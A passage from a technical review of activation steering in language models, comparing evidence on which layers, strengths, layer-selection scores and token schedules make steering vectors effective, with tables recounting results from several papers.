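| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 |

A gap of 2.49 means the two probabilities typically differ by a factor of about 12, and a gap of 0.73 means a factor of about 2. The deeper edit was better in all 11 models and on all four sets of questions.

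The task explains the pattern. Overwriting an activation removes everything prompt A had put there. If the edit replaced everything the later layers read, the two outputs would be identical. The remaining gap must come from activations the edit left alone, such as those of prompt A's other tokens, which later layers still read through attention. A deeper edit leaves fewer layers to bring those differences back in. This fits the finding in *Semantic Gravity Wells* that swapping a single position in the early layers had no effect.

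Liu and Chu already had a finished activation from prompt B, containing everything the model had computed about it, and they measured success by how closely the output matched prompt B's. In ordinary steering, someone who wants a model to be more honest has only a general direction, and the remaining layers must compute what honesty means for the question at hand. The study is good evidence that the best depth depends on the task, but it gives no reason to add ordinary steering vectors three quarters of the way through the network.

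### Strength and depth

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strong steering had to be at different layers of two Gemma-2 models. For each of 75 to 100 refusal-related features per layer, they looked for the smallest coefficient, up to 20, that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the target | Average coefficient for the rest |
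|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.77 | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 0.85 | 27% | 3.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.48 | 3% | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 0.86 | 46% | 4.83 |

In both models, the deeper layer required stronger steering. The averages understate the increase because they exclude features that never reached the target, and there were many more of these at the deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, where every feature reached the target, the average also rose, from 6.11 at layer 15 to 6.71 at layer 23. Because the features differ from layer to layer, these averages compare typical features at each depth, not the same vector applied at different depths.

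At layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, the outputs became too incoherent to score. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the activations, which was about 188 at that layer and 75 at layer 22, and say that the same coefficients therefore steered the model about 2.5 times as strongly. But their printed formula does not scale the intervention with activation size, and without that scaling, a fixed coefficient would be weaker relative to larger activations. Under either explanation, the same coefficient produced different steering strengths at the two layers.

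Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the vector to the length of each activation:

h′ = h + s·‖h‖·v

When v has length 1, a dose s of 0.2 turns an activation perpendicular to v by about 11 degrees at any layer. The effect of a dose still depended on the layer. The best dose tested was +0.2 at both layers 15 and 21, but the range of helpful doses was narrower at layer 21. At layer 15, a dose of +0.4 left the model worse than with no steering. Reversing the vector there did much more harm. A dose of −0.2 lowered the score by 7.1 percentage points, and −0.3 lowered it by 11.2 points, or 71% of the unsteered score. Negative doses did less damage at layer 21. A dose tuned at one layer may therefore not be safe at another, even when both are measured in the same unit.

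### Vectors trained for each layer

Most sweeps change both the source of the vector and the layer that receives it. Sinii and colleagues largely avoided this by using reinforcement learning to train a separate vector at each layer. The training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each layer's result estimates the best that a single added vector can do there.

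For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 14.3% before training and 43.8% after training the whole model. A single vector at any layer from 0 to 22 gave 35.1% to 40.1%, with the highest scores at layers 14 and 16. Accuracy fell to about 21% at layers 23 and 24. The paper attributes this drop to a normalisation step in layer 25. Accuracy recovered to 38.2% at layer 25 and was 29.4% at the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher with the vector at layers 8 to 15, where accuracy was 23.1% to 24.7%, but the layers before and just after that range were only one to three points lower.

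The high scores in the first layers show that early edits can work. Training can find a vector that later layers will turn into the right behaviour, whereas a vector taken from recorded activations can only contain what the model has computed by that layer. Middle layers may therefore look better partly because their recorded activations provide better vectors.

Sinii and colleagues tested whether the vectors reach similar accuracy because they all do the same thing, with an early vector turning into the later ones as it moves up the network. They measured the shift that each vector caused at every later layer and found it nearly orthogonal to the vector trained there. Orthogonal vectors can still produce the same behaviour, so they also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the originals. The new vectors performed worse, which suggests that vectors at different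 layers work through different mechanisms.

The effects of steering at different layers become similar again near the output. At the end of the network, the average shifts caused by vectors at any two layers except the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, while the last layer's shift had a similarity of only around 0.21 to the others. This is a reason for caution about the fading experiments, because an edit can lose its original direction within a few layers and still determine the answer.

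### Peaks, bands and dose

None of these sweeps shows convincingly that one layer is much better than its neighbours. The trained vectors, which have the most precise measurements, perform almost equally well across a wide range of layers, with sharp drops only at particular layers near the end. The hacking sweep is consistent with this pattern but too noisy to confirm it. When a sweep produces a narrow peak, the result should first be checked with more seeds and a strength tuned separately for each layer.

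The advice to steer at middle layers is a reasonable starting point for difference-in-means vectors, provided that "middle" means a band covering perhaps a third of the network or more. The evidence against steering in the last few layers is stronger than the evidence against steering in early ones. Vectors in the last few layers did worse or needed to be applied more strongly in the hacking, Gemma and trained-vector experiments, while the evidence against early layers comes mostly from vectors that may have been weak or badly built.

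Within the band, the steering strength, including its sign, can matter more than the layer. In the hacking experiment, the best and worst layers between 12 and 24 differed by 1.8 points, while using a vector with the wrong sign made the result up to 11.2 points worse. With few test runs, it is therefore better to try several strengths at a few well-spaced layers, with repeated seeds, than to try every layer once.

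## Choosing a steering layer without trying every layer

Sweeping single layers is affordable on a small model. Steering several layers at once can be stronger, but the number of possible choices soon becomes too large to test. There are this many ways to pick K layers out of L:

C(L, K) = L! / (K! (L − K)!)

A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three. Testing each set of three at five strengths would take 24,800 steered runs. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks layers with a score instead of steering at all of them. Such layer selectors need little extra computation because they reuse the activations that the model produces at every layer when it is run on examples to build the steering vector.

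### Scores based on separation

The simplest selector treats the steering vector as a probe. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, build a difference in means at each layer, use it to classify the same examples, and compute the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged examples that show the behaviour, and recall is the share of examples with the behaviour that the classifier flags. Suppose 100 examples show the behaviour and the vector at some layer flags 80 examples, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6, and their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.67. Vogels and colleagues steer at every layer with an F1 above 0.7, so they would skip this layer.

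On Gemma-2-2B, steering became less effective when the threshold was raised beyond about 0.8. The proposed explanation is that a strict threshold leaves too few interventions. Because the threshold changes how many layers are steered as well as which ones, the experiment can't show whether choosing layers by F1 works better than choosing them at random.

LayerNavigator ranks the layers and steers at the top K. Its score is the sum of two terms, which Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, write out as follows:

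D = (vᵀ S_b v) / (vᵀ S_t v)

C = average over all pairs of cos(v, δᵢ)

score = D + C

Here v is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and δᵢ is the difference between the two activations of pair i. S_b measures the scatter between the averages of the two classes (with and without the behaviour), and S_t measures the total scatter. D, the discriminability, is the fraction of the variation along v due to the difference between the classes. If the class averages lie one unit on either side of their midpoint and each class has a variance of 1, D is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. C, the consistency, is high when the individual pairs differ in roughly the same direction as the average difference.

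Other selection methods are variations on the same idea. *Selective Steering* (2026) uses only layers where the two classes' average projections have opposite signs. This rule would accept a layer with averages of 1 and −1 but reject one with averages of 10 and 2, no matter how cleanly the classes separate there. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on the activations of each attention head or layer and scores how well its codes distinguish the two classes, which takes much more compute than reusing stored activations.

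### Scoring the spread of the differences

Nguyen and colleagues argue that these scores leave out something important. D never looks at the individual differences, and C looks only at their directions, so neither registers how widely the differences spread. Their own selector, TopoSteer, measures the spread in four steps:

1. Standardise the activations at a layer by subtracting the mean of each coordinate and dividing by its standard deviation.
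2. Subtract the two activations in each pair to get the differences δ₁ to δ_N, and treat each difference as a point in space.
3. Join all the points with the shortest possible set of straight lines between them, called a minimum spanning tree, and add up the lengths.
4. Steer at the K layers with the longest trees, using each layer's ordinary difference-in-means vector.

Suppose three differences in two dimensions are at (0,0), (3,0) and (3,4). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. The tree uses the two shorter lines, so its length is 7. Halving all three differences halves the length to 3.5.

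Shifting all three points by the same amount leaves the length at 7 but changes the steering vector, which is the average of the differences (in standardised coordinates). For example, a shift of 10 units along the first axis moves the average from (2, 1.33) to (12, 1.33), which makes the vector about five times as long but doesn't change the score.

The gap between the classes lowers the score through the standardisation. If the gap is spread evenly over the coordinates, it shortens the tree by a factor of √(1 + ρ), where ρ is the squared gap divided by four times the variance within a class. In the earlier example with D = 0.5, the gap is 2 and the variance is 1, so ρ is 1 and the gap shortens the tree by a factor of about 1.4.

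Nguyen and colleagues prove that TopoSteer and discriminability (D) can rank layers in opposite orders. When examples scatter more widely around fixed class averages, the tree gets longer and D falls. In their two-dimensional illustration, quadrupling the scatter lengthens the tree from 4.8 to 19.2 and lowers D from 0.98 to 0.78.

The proof doesn't establish which order is better for steering. A single average represents a tight cluster of differences better than a scattered one, which would be a reason to prefer short trees. In one of the paper's simulations, differences that fell into two separate clusters, which an average between them represents poorly, had a longer tree than a single cluster once the classes were far enough apart. The paper suggests checking what share of the tree's length comes from its longest line (4/7 in the three-point example). A large share may mean that the differences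 have split into groups or that one example is an outlier.

### Recounting the comparison with LayerNavigator

Nguyen and colleagues tested the selectors on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The six tasks were sets of Yes/No questions about persona traits such as conscientiousness and interest in self-improvement. Each task had about 700 pairs for building the vectors and 100 test questions. They measured the average probability that the steered model gave to the answer matching the persona. All vectors had a strength of 1. For the random baseline, they drew layers from the middle third of the network, once for each combination of task and number of layers.

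They also tested a variant of TopoSteer that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree. These are the results for two of the models, averaged over the six tasks:

| Selector | Qwen-3B, one layer | Qwen-3B, two layers | Qwen-3B, three layers | Qwen-7B, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 85.2% |
| Discriminability only | 61.1% | 59.6% | 56.4% | 85.9% |
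| Random, middle third | 63.9% | 62.0% | 61.6% | 85.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 64.3% | 64.2% | 66.2% | 85.6% |
| TopoSteer, standard | 64.9% | 60.9% | 61.1% | 85.8% |
| TopoSteer, unit length | 71.8% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 85.7% |

On Qwen-7B, the selectors perform about equally because steering one layer at this strength hardly changes the model. The best result is only 0.7 points above no steering. The choice matters much more on Qwen-3B, where steering three layers chosen by discriminability makes the model 8 points worse than no steering, while steering three layers chosen by the unit-length variant makes it 15 points better.

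The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Those are the results of the unit-length variant. The standard score, which the paper's theory is about, won 7, tied 1 and lost 7:

| Layers steered | Standard score: wins, ties, losses | Unit length: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3, 0, 2 | 3, 0, 2 |
| Two | 1, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 1 |
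| Three | 3, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 1 |
| Total | 7, 1, 7 | 10, 1, 4 |

The standard score's average advantage over LayerNavigator was 0.1 percentage points. The unit-length variant's was 2.7 points, but it shrinks to 0.5 without Qwen-3B.

This is a serious problem for the theory. Nguyen and colleagues criticise the consistency term for discarding the size of the differences, yet the variant that did better discards it too. For two differences of length 1, the squared distance between them is

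‖δᵢ − δⱼ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(δᵢ, δⱼ)

A long tree therefore means that the examples disagree about the direction, and the variant favours layers where they disagree most. LayerNavigator's consistency term gives higher scores to layers where they agree. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* also favours agreement, scoring each layer by the average cosine between all pairs of differences, and found that strong steering was more common at high-scoring layers. It had a judge model rate free text, while the variant was tested on a different measure, but the two rules are nearly opposite and can't both explain why a layer works.

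The variant may have succeeded on Qwen-3B simply because it chose layers near the end of the network. It ranked layer 35, the last one, first on all six tasks, and most of its other choices were layers 33 and 34. A fixed rule to steer there would have given almost the same results without looking at any activations. The success is still surprising, because a vector added after the last layer favours the same words whatever the question. Half of the training pairs had Yes as the matching answer and half had No, so a constant push towards either word should help mainly by correcting a bias the model already had. Steering free text at the same layers would be a good test of whether the persona changed at all.

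The gain also came with less fluent text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is and rises as the text becomes less fluent. Averaged over the tasks, the model's perplexity was 4.8 without steering, 5.3 with three random layers, 8.6 with the variant's three layers, and 9.7 with LayerNavigator's.

### Applying the output matrix early

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, takes a different approach, called the Linear Accessibility Profile. The profile applies the model's output matrix W, with the final normalisation step, to the activation at every layer instead of only the last, a technique known as the logit lens. Its main measure is the share of prompts for which the correct answer already has the highest score:

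A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) · (number of prompts where the top token of W·norm(h_ℓ) is correct)

If "France" scores highest at some layer for 28 of 100 prompts like "Paris is the capital of", A_lin at that layer is 0.28. The reasoning is that adding a vector v to the activation adds roughly W·v to the scores, so steering should work where the model's representation of the concept already lines up with the right output tokens.

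The profile is better at predicting which concepts can be steered than at choosing a layer. Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. For each family, Billa compared the highest A_lin with the largest increase in the target answer's probability from steering at any layer. Across 24 families and five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the families in the same order.

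Part of this correlation comes from families where both numbers are close to zero. Among families whose highest A_lin is above 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B. It stays at 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three models, although only 10 to 14 families per model remain. The profile is therefore useful for ruling out unpromising concepts and, on some models, for ranking the rest.

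For choosing a layer, Billa used five broader sets of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. The table gives the rise in the target token's probability, where 0.350 means 35 percentage points:

| Prompts | Best layer found by a full sweep | Layer with the highest A_lin | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences (days, months) | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word changes (opposites, plurals) | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
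| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

Choosing a layer from the profile works very well, but always steering at the second-to-last layer does as well on three sets and reaches 92% and 79% of the best result on the other two. The geography result also depends on excluding the final layer, where the logit lens behaves oddly. When that layer is included, the profile selects it, and steering there achieves 0.1% of the best result.

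Steering has little effect on some concepts with a high A_lin. For odd and even numbers, A_lin reached 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. The vector did not point towards the word "odd", which ranked below 13,000th among the tokens it promoted. For plants and animals, A_lin reached 0.49 but the probability rose by only 0.04, while for solids and liquids, A_lin reached 0.21 and the probability rose by 0.15. Billa also counts gender as a failure, with a rise of 0.012, but the paper's table of families lists a rise of 0.151 for gender, one of the largest in the table.

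All of these tasks have single-token answers, which probably explains why the profile points to such late layers. In all four transformer models Billa checked, A_lin was zero for roughly the first 70% to 80% of the network. Getting Gemma-2-2B to answer "Paris" where it would normally say "London" required steering at a late layer. Steering at layer 13, in the middle of the network, left the completions unchanged, while steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Choosing the next word is a different task from making a model more cautious over a whole answer. Billa did steer refusal in a small Llama model, but chose the layer by how well harmful and harmless prompts separated there, so that experiment doesn't test A_lin.

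Billa's results also show that a selector based on separation can pick a poor layer for steering. A trained classifier distinguished the target prompts from the rest with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. For the sequences, however, steering at the classifier's most accurate layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004.

### Selectors against random layers

A selector is worth using only if it beats a choice that needs no score. Nguyen and colleagues made this a fairly demanding test by drawing the random layers from the middle third, which amounts to following the usual advice. The table counts how often each selector beat the random choice across five models and one to three layers, and gives the average margin in percentage points:

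| Selector | Better than random | Margin on the two 3B models | Margin on the 7B, 8B and 32B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability only | 5 of 15 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| LayerNavigator | 13 of 15 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| TopoSteer, standard | 12 of 15 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| TopoSteer, unit length | 13 of 15 | +9.0 | +0.7 |

Choosing layers by discriminability alone was no better than chance and often worse. The other selectors won most comparisons, so their scores probably contain some information, but on the larger models they gained less than a point on average. With a single random draw per task and 100 test questions, a difference that small could easily be noise. The unit-length variant's large margin on the 3B models comes mostly from Qwen-3B, where it kept choosing layers at the end of the network.

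Some layer choices work better than these. Nguyen and colleagues searched a large collection of related scores, distance measures and numbers of layers for the best combination on each model and task. The best combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, with an average gain of 4 points. On Qwen-3B, the best combination raised conscientiousness to 92%, while LayerNavigator's best result was 61%, below the unsteered model. But they picked each combination after seeing the results, and no single score was best everywhere, so nobody could have known in advance which one to use. A selector that chooses layers for each input beat TopoSteer by 2.4 points on average, but it first needs steered runs on labelled examples.

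Selectors look more useful for making a shortlist. *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, ranks layers by d′, a measure of how well the training examples separate along the steering vector. *Sweep Less, Steer More*, by Hundia and colleagues, applies this ranking to open-ended answers. For vectors averaged over the whole response, steering at the top-ranked layer gave a median of 89% of the improvement at the best layer, and steering at the best of the top three gave 100%. Testing one or three layers took 5 or 15 steered runs instead of 110. The shortlist was less reliable for vectors built from the last token, and it could miss badly. For survival instinct on Llama, the best of the three layers scored 0.26 below the best layer overall on a scale from 0 to 1.

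Discriminability did well here but badly in the persona tests, perhaps partly because the two studies handled steering strength differently. Judging by the run counts, Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used a strength of 1 everywhere. When only one strength is tested, a selector can lose even if it chose a good layer, because that layer may need a different strength.

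*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* likewise uses its cosine score to narrow a search over layers and strengths. Keeping only the 15 highest-scoring layers cut the trials needed to reach 95% of the best result by 39.8% on average. Both methods need fewer runs than a full search, but so would a shortlist of well-spaced middle layers, which would often contain a good layer if the useful ones form a broad band. A fair test would compare a selector's three layers with three evenly spaced ones, using the same number of steered runs for each.

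No selector has yet reliably beaten randomly chosen middle layers by a useful margin across models. For a new model, testing a selector's top choice alongside a few spread-out layers is safer than trusting its ranking. If the target is a single word, at least one candidate should be near the end of the network.

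## Different layers for different inputs, and several layers at once

Selectors such as LayerNavigator and TopoSteer steer every input at the same layers, which may not suit all inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved 29% to 43% of test samples away from the target behaviour, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. If some of those samples needed a different layer, choosing a layer for each input could steer them correctly.

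### How the best layer can depend on the input

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil and colleagues first prove that this can happen, using a tiny model with four tokens. Each activation in its first two layers is a pair of numbers, and the second layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The steering vectors are (1, −6) for layer 1 and (1, 4) for layer 2.

One token has the activation (1, −32) at layer 1. Adding the layer-1 vector changes this to (2, −38). Layer 2 then sets −38 to zero, so only the vector's first number has any effect, and the token's score for the target behaviour rises from 1 to 3. Using the layer-2 vector instead lowers the score to 0, because it is added after negative numbers are set to zero and both of its numbers take effect. For a token with the activation (1, 16), nothing is set to zero and the effects are reversed. Steering at layer 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, while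 steering at layer 2 raises it to 6.

Gadgil and colleagues chose these numbers to make the example work, and it works only if the behaviour score is nonlinear in the model's outputs. The example shows that the best layer can vary, but not how often it does in a real model.

### The ceiling for one layer per input

To find out, they used 13 datasets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions each, on traits such as narcissism and willingness to accept a new goal. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with difference-in-means vectors and measured steerability for every question at every layer. As a baseline, they used a fixed layer for each dataset, the one with the highest average steerability.

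Using each question's own best layer instead of one fixed layer raised steerability by an average of 55% for Llama and 86% for Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen, or 12% and 16% of the network's depth.

These figures overstate what anyone could gain in practice, because the same measurements choose the layer and score it. Suppose that all L layers work equally well, and that each measured slope is a common value m plus a random deviation with standard deviation σ. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, the highest slope is on average

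m + 2.07σ for 32 layers, and m + 2.16σ for 40 layers

Picking the best layer then produces a gain even though no layer is better than any other. The fixed layer's average steerability on held-out questions was 1.26 for Llama and 1.49 for Qwen. A σ of 0.33 for Llama and 0.59 for Qwen would be enough to produce the whole ceiling. Deviations of that size are plausible, since about a quarter of the Llama questions had a negative slope at the fixed layer despite the average of 1.26. But neighbouring layers probably deviate together, which would reduce the gain from selection.

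The noise here comes from details of the question that happen to favour one layer, not from randomness in the computation. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, ran the same search for the best layer twice, and only 3.0% of the choices changed, all of them near-ties. Tan and colleagues report in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that biases towards particular answer options explain much of the variation between questions in some datasets. If swapping options A and B changes the best layer, that layer has little to do with the behaviour. A fairer ceiling would come from choosing the layer on one version of a question and scoring it on another.

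Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the layers are not equally good. Gadgil and colleagues found that each question's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average, but the fourth-best did not. If all 32 layers were equally good, the fourth-highest measurement would still be well above the average, so it should have beaten the fixed layer too. But this doesn't show that different questions need different layers, because the same result would occur if the same few layers were good for every question.

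### Predicting the layer from the prompt

A better test is to predict the right layer for a new question. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this. It takes an embedding of the prompt (a vector that a separate model produces to represent the text's meaning) and outputs a layer. They used the best layers for 400 questions per dataset as training labels and tested the network on another 500. They also combined it with Learn to Steer, a method that generates a different steering vector for each input.

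| Model | Steering vector | Steerability at the fixed layer | At the predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Difference in means | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Generated for each input | 2.10 | 2.36 | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Difference in means | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Generated for each input | 1.89 | 2.07 | 10% |

Selection noise cannot explain these gains, because the network had not seen the test questions. However, they are only about a third of the ceiling for Llama and a seventh for Qwen. The researchers raised the gains slightly, to 22% and 17%, by changing the training labels. When a question's best layer was rarely the best for others, they used its second- or third-best layer if that one was more common. Generating a vector for each input helped more than choosing a layer for each input, at least on these questions.

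The network also worked on prompts with an added sentence telling the model that it did or did not have the trait. Although it was trained only on the original prompts, it beat the fixed layer by 14% to 47% on Llama and 12% to 29% on Qwen. The change in prompts was mild, since the questions still came from the same datasets.

Both models are old, and choosing between two letters is far from ordinary use. Gadgil and colleagues therefore added Qwen3-32B, where the predicted layer raised steerability from 0.23 to 0.99. The fixed layer was a weak baseline there, since it moved only 52% of questions in the right direction. They also added tests of truthfulness and safety with full-sentence answers, and the predicted layer usually did better. But those tests compare the probabilities of a good and a bad reference answer. A judge model rated the steered models' own text for fluency and coherence,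 not for safety or truthfulness.

### Several layers and the total strength

A single edit can fade in later layers, which is one reason to steer at several. Gadgil and colleagues tried steering at the network's top two or three layers. With difference-in-means vectors, using two layers raised steerability from 1.50 to 1.75 on Llama and from 1.68 to 2.09 on Qwen, and adding a third didn't improve it further. With vectors generated for each input, a second layer cut steerability roughly in half on the multiple-choice questions but raised it on the full-sentence answers.

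As in the experiments on fading edits, these gains may come from the larger total change rather than from spreading the edit. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) controls for this by dividing a fixed total strength among layers, following a bell curve over depth. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, this beat steering a single layer in six of seven models. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 27.0 without steering, 24.4 with one steered layer and 33.9 with the bell curve. Mistral-7B was the exception, scoring 40.7 with one layer and 32.9 with the curve. Spreading the edit looks like a good default when the right layer is unknown, although a well-chosen single layer can still be better.

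### Ranking several layers for each input

Choosing several layers separately for each input is harder, because a search requires a way to measure which result is better. Nelwan and Wicaksono used Yes/No questions about six persona traits. The answer that matches a trait is Yes for some questions and No for others, so a search that steers at each layer and keeps the best one needs the correct answer in advance, which a deployed system doesn't have. The network of Gadgil and colleagues needs correct answers only during training, but they trained it to pick a single layer.

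*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) gets around the problem by choosing, for each prompt, the layer where steering changes the output most, whatever the direction of the change. A large change can be harmful, so the method gives this layer a weight of only 0.2 and a fixed layer a weight of 0.8. The combination worked better than either layer alone.

Nelwan and Wicaksono instead predict the correct answer. Their method has four parts:

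1. For 200 training questions per trait, steer at each of the 32 layers alone and record how much the probability of the correct answer g rises. For question x and layer ℓ, this is m_ℓ(x) = P(g | x, steered at ℓ) − P(g | x). The greedy choice is the K layers with the largest rises.
2. Train a small network, the ranker, to predict from the prompt's embedding how the layers compare.
3. Train a classifier on the same embedding to predict whether the correct answer is Yes or No.
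4. For a new question, add layers in the ranker's order. After each one, a gate runs the steered model briefly and checks the predicted answer's probability. It stops when the probability rises by less than 0.1 percentage points, or when the model puts too little probability on Yes and No together. It never uses more than five layers, or three if the unsteered model considered the predicted answer unlikely.

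The greedy choice ignores how layers interact, but it achieved 93% to 100% of the improvement of the best set found by testing all 4,960 sets of three layers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 68% to 98% on Aya-Expanse-8B, depending on the trait. The useful layers were mostly in the middle of the network, where the steering vectors pointed in similar directions (an average cosine of 0.65 on Llama), so one could often replace another.

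The next table shows the average increase in the correct answer's probability when three layers are steered at full strength with no gate. It leaves out questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of at least 99%.

| How the three layers were chosen | Uses correct answers to the test questions | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all inputs, by LayerNavigator | no | 20.1 points | 0.6 points |
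| Same for all inputs, highest average effect | yes | 24.1 points | 14.6 points |
| For each input, by the ranker | no | 30.3 points | 15.1 points |
| For each input, greedy | yes | 31.4 points | 18.3 points |
| For each input, best of all 4,960 sets | yes | 32.5 points | 21.7 points |

On average across traits, the ranker recovered 93% of the best sets' improvement on Llama and 65% on Aya. It clearly beat LayerNavigator. It was significantly better than the fixed layers with the highest average effect in only 3 of 24 comparisons, and significantly worse in 3. Those fixed layers are a demanding baseline because they were chosen using the test answers. A comparison with fixed layers chosen using the 200 training questions would be more useful.

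Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing whether the correct answer is Yes or No. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered each question with the best layers for a different question that had the same correct answer. On Llama, this gave 85% to 93% of the improvement from the question's own best layers. For one trait, borrowing layers from questions with the opposite answer cut the improvement from 30 points to 13. They treat the advantage of a question's own layers as evidence that the best choice is specific to the input. But this comparison has the same selection problem, because those layers were already the best of 4,960 sets for that question, so borrowed ones could never beat them.

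On Llama, then, two fixed sets of layers, one for Yes and one for No, might do nearly as well as choosing layers for each input. On Aya, borrowed layers gave only 50% to 78%. Differences between inputs may matter more there, but the lower figures could also reflect noise, since some traits had fewer than 20 usable questions. The same Yes/No split could explain part of the gain in *Where to Steer*, since eight of its 13 datasets also use Yes/No answers.

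The classifier was wrong on only 3.4% of test questions, so a system could give the answer directly without steering. The method would be more valuable for free text, where no single word is the correct answer, but neither the classifier nor the gate has an obvious equivalent there.

### Steering too many layers

Nelwan and Wicaksono also asked the steered models to explain their answers and measured the perplexity of the explanations. The worst results came from Llama on questions about the desire to create allies. When they steered the fixed layers with the highest average effect, perplexity rose by 180 with three layers and by 810 with four. Across all methods and traits, perplexity rose by more than 100 in 942 explanations, and 915 of them came from this trait on Llama. Of those 915, 30 came from steering three layers, 261 from four and 624 from five.

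The total strength explains this better than the number of layers. Five vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.65 add up to a vector about 4.2 times as long as one of them. When the researchers divided the strength at each layer by √K, which reduces the total to about 1.9 times the length of one vector, none of the severe cases occurred. Steering all 32 layers of Llama at full strength lowered the probability of the correct answer by 12 to 32 points, but steering them with the strength divided by √32 raised it by 8 to 12 points.

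The paper's results suggest that gentler steering preserves fluency at least as well as choosing the right layers, although the paper concludes that safety comes from layer choice rather than gentle steering. On the allies questions, the gate reduced the ranker's average rise in perplexity from 45 to 20, but also reduced the gain in the correct answer's probability from 15.9 points to 10.6. Dividing the strength by √3 instead held the rise in perplexity to 3, and reduced the gain by about a quarter on average across Llama's traits. When adding layers, it therefore makes sense to lower the strength at each one before building a gate.

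### Changing layers during the answer

The best layer could also change from one token to the next. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) steers a model towards several personas at once and chooses a layer for each persona at every generated token. It computes the cosine between the activation at each layer and each persona's vector, averages it over the last 32 tokens, and subtracts its usual level and the scores of the other personas. It then applies each persona's vector at the layer where that persona's adjusted score is highest.

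This gave the highest steerability in 21 of 28 comparisons with methods that use fixed layers. But it also steered the prompt, and when the researchers tested the two parts separately, steering the prompt accounted for most of the gain. Changing layers during the answer added a significant gain in only one of the combinations of model and vector type tested. The score may be part of the problem, because a high cosine means that the activation already points towards the persona at that layer, but doesn't guarantee that pushing it further there will change the answer.

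## Steering the prompt, its last token or every generated token

Choosing a layer still leaves open which tokens should receive the vector. Most published work follows one of four schedules. With a 12-token prompt, they look like this:

| Schedule | Tokens steered | Earliest token of the answer it can change |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 1 to 12 | the first |
| Last prompt token only | 12 | the first |
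| All generated tokens | 13 onwards | the second |
| All tokens | 1 onwards | the first |

The names for these placements can be misleading. The model computes the first generated token from the vector at the last prompt token, so an edit "at the first generation step" is an edit to the last prompt token. Panickssery and colleagues steer every position after the prompt, while the full steering that Zhu and Zhu use as a baseline starts at the last prompt token.

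The maximum strength also depends heavily on the schedule. The limits Gao and colleagues measured, given earlier, were 3 to 5 when steering covered the whole prompt and 50 to 80 when it covered only the last prompt token or only the generated tokens. All the vectors were differences in means recorded at the last prompt token, so the gap comes from the schedule. Anyone who copies a strength from a paper but uses a different schedule could be off by a factor of ten or more.

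The number of edits explains only part of the gap. Steering up to 32 generated tokens was no more harmful than steering one prompt token, but steering the prompt as well lowered that limit to 3 generated tokens. Edits to the prompt seem to cause most of the harm, plausibly because they distort the model's only record of the question, while steering only the generated tokens leaves that record intact.

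### How a brief edit can last

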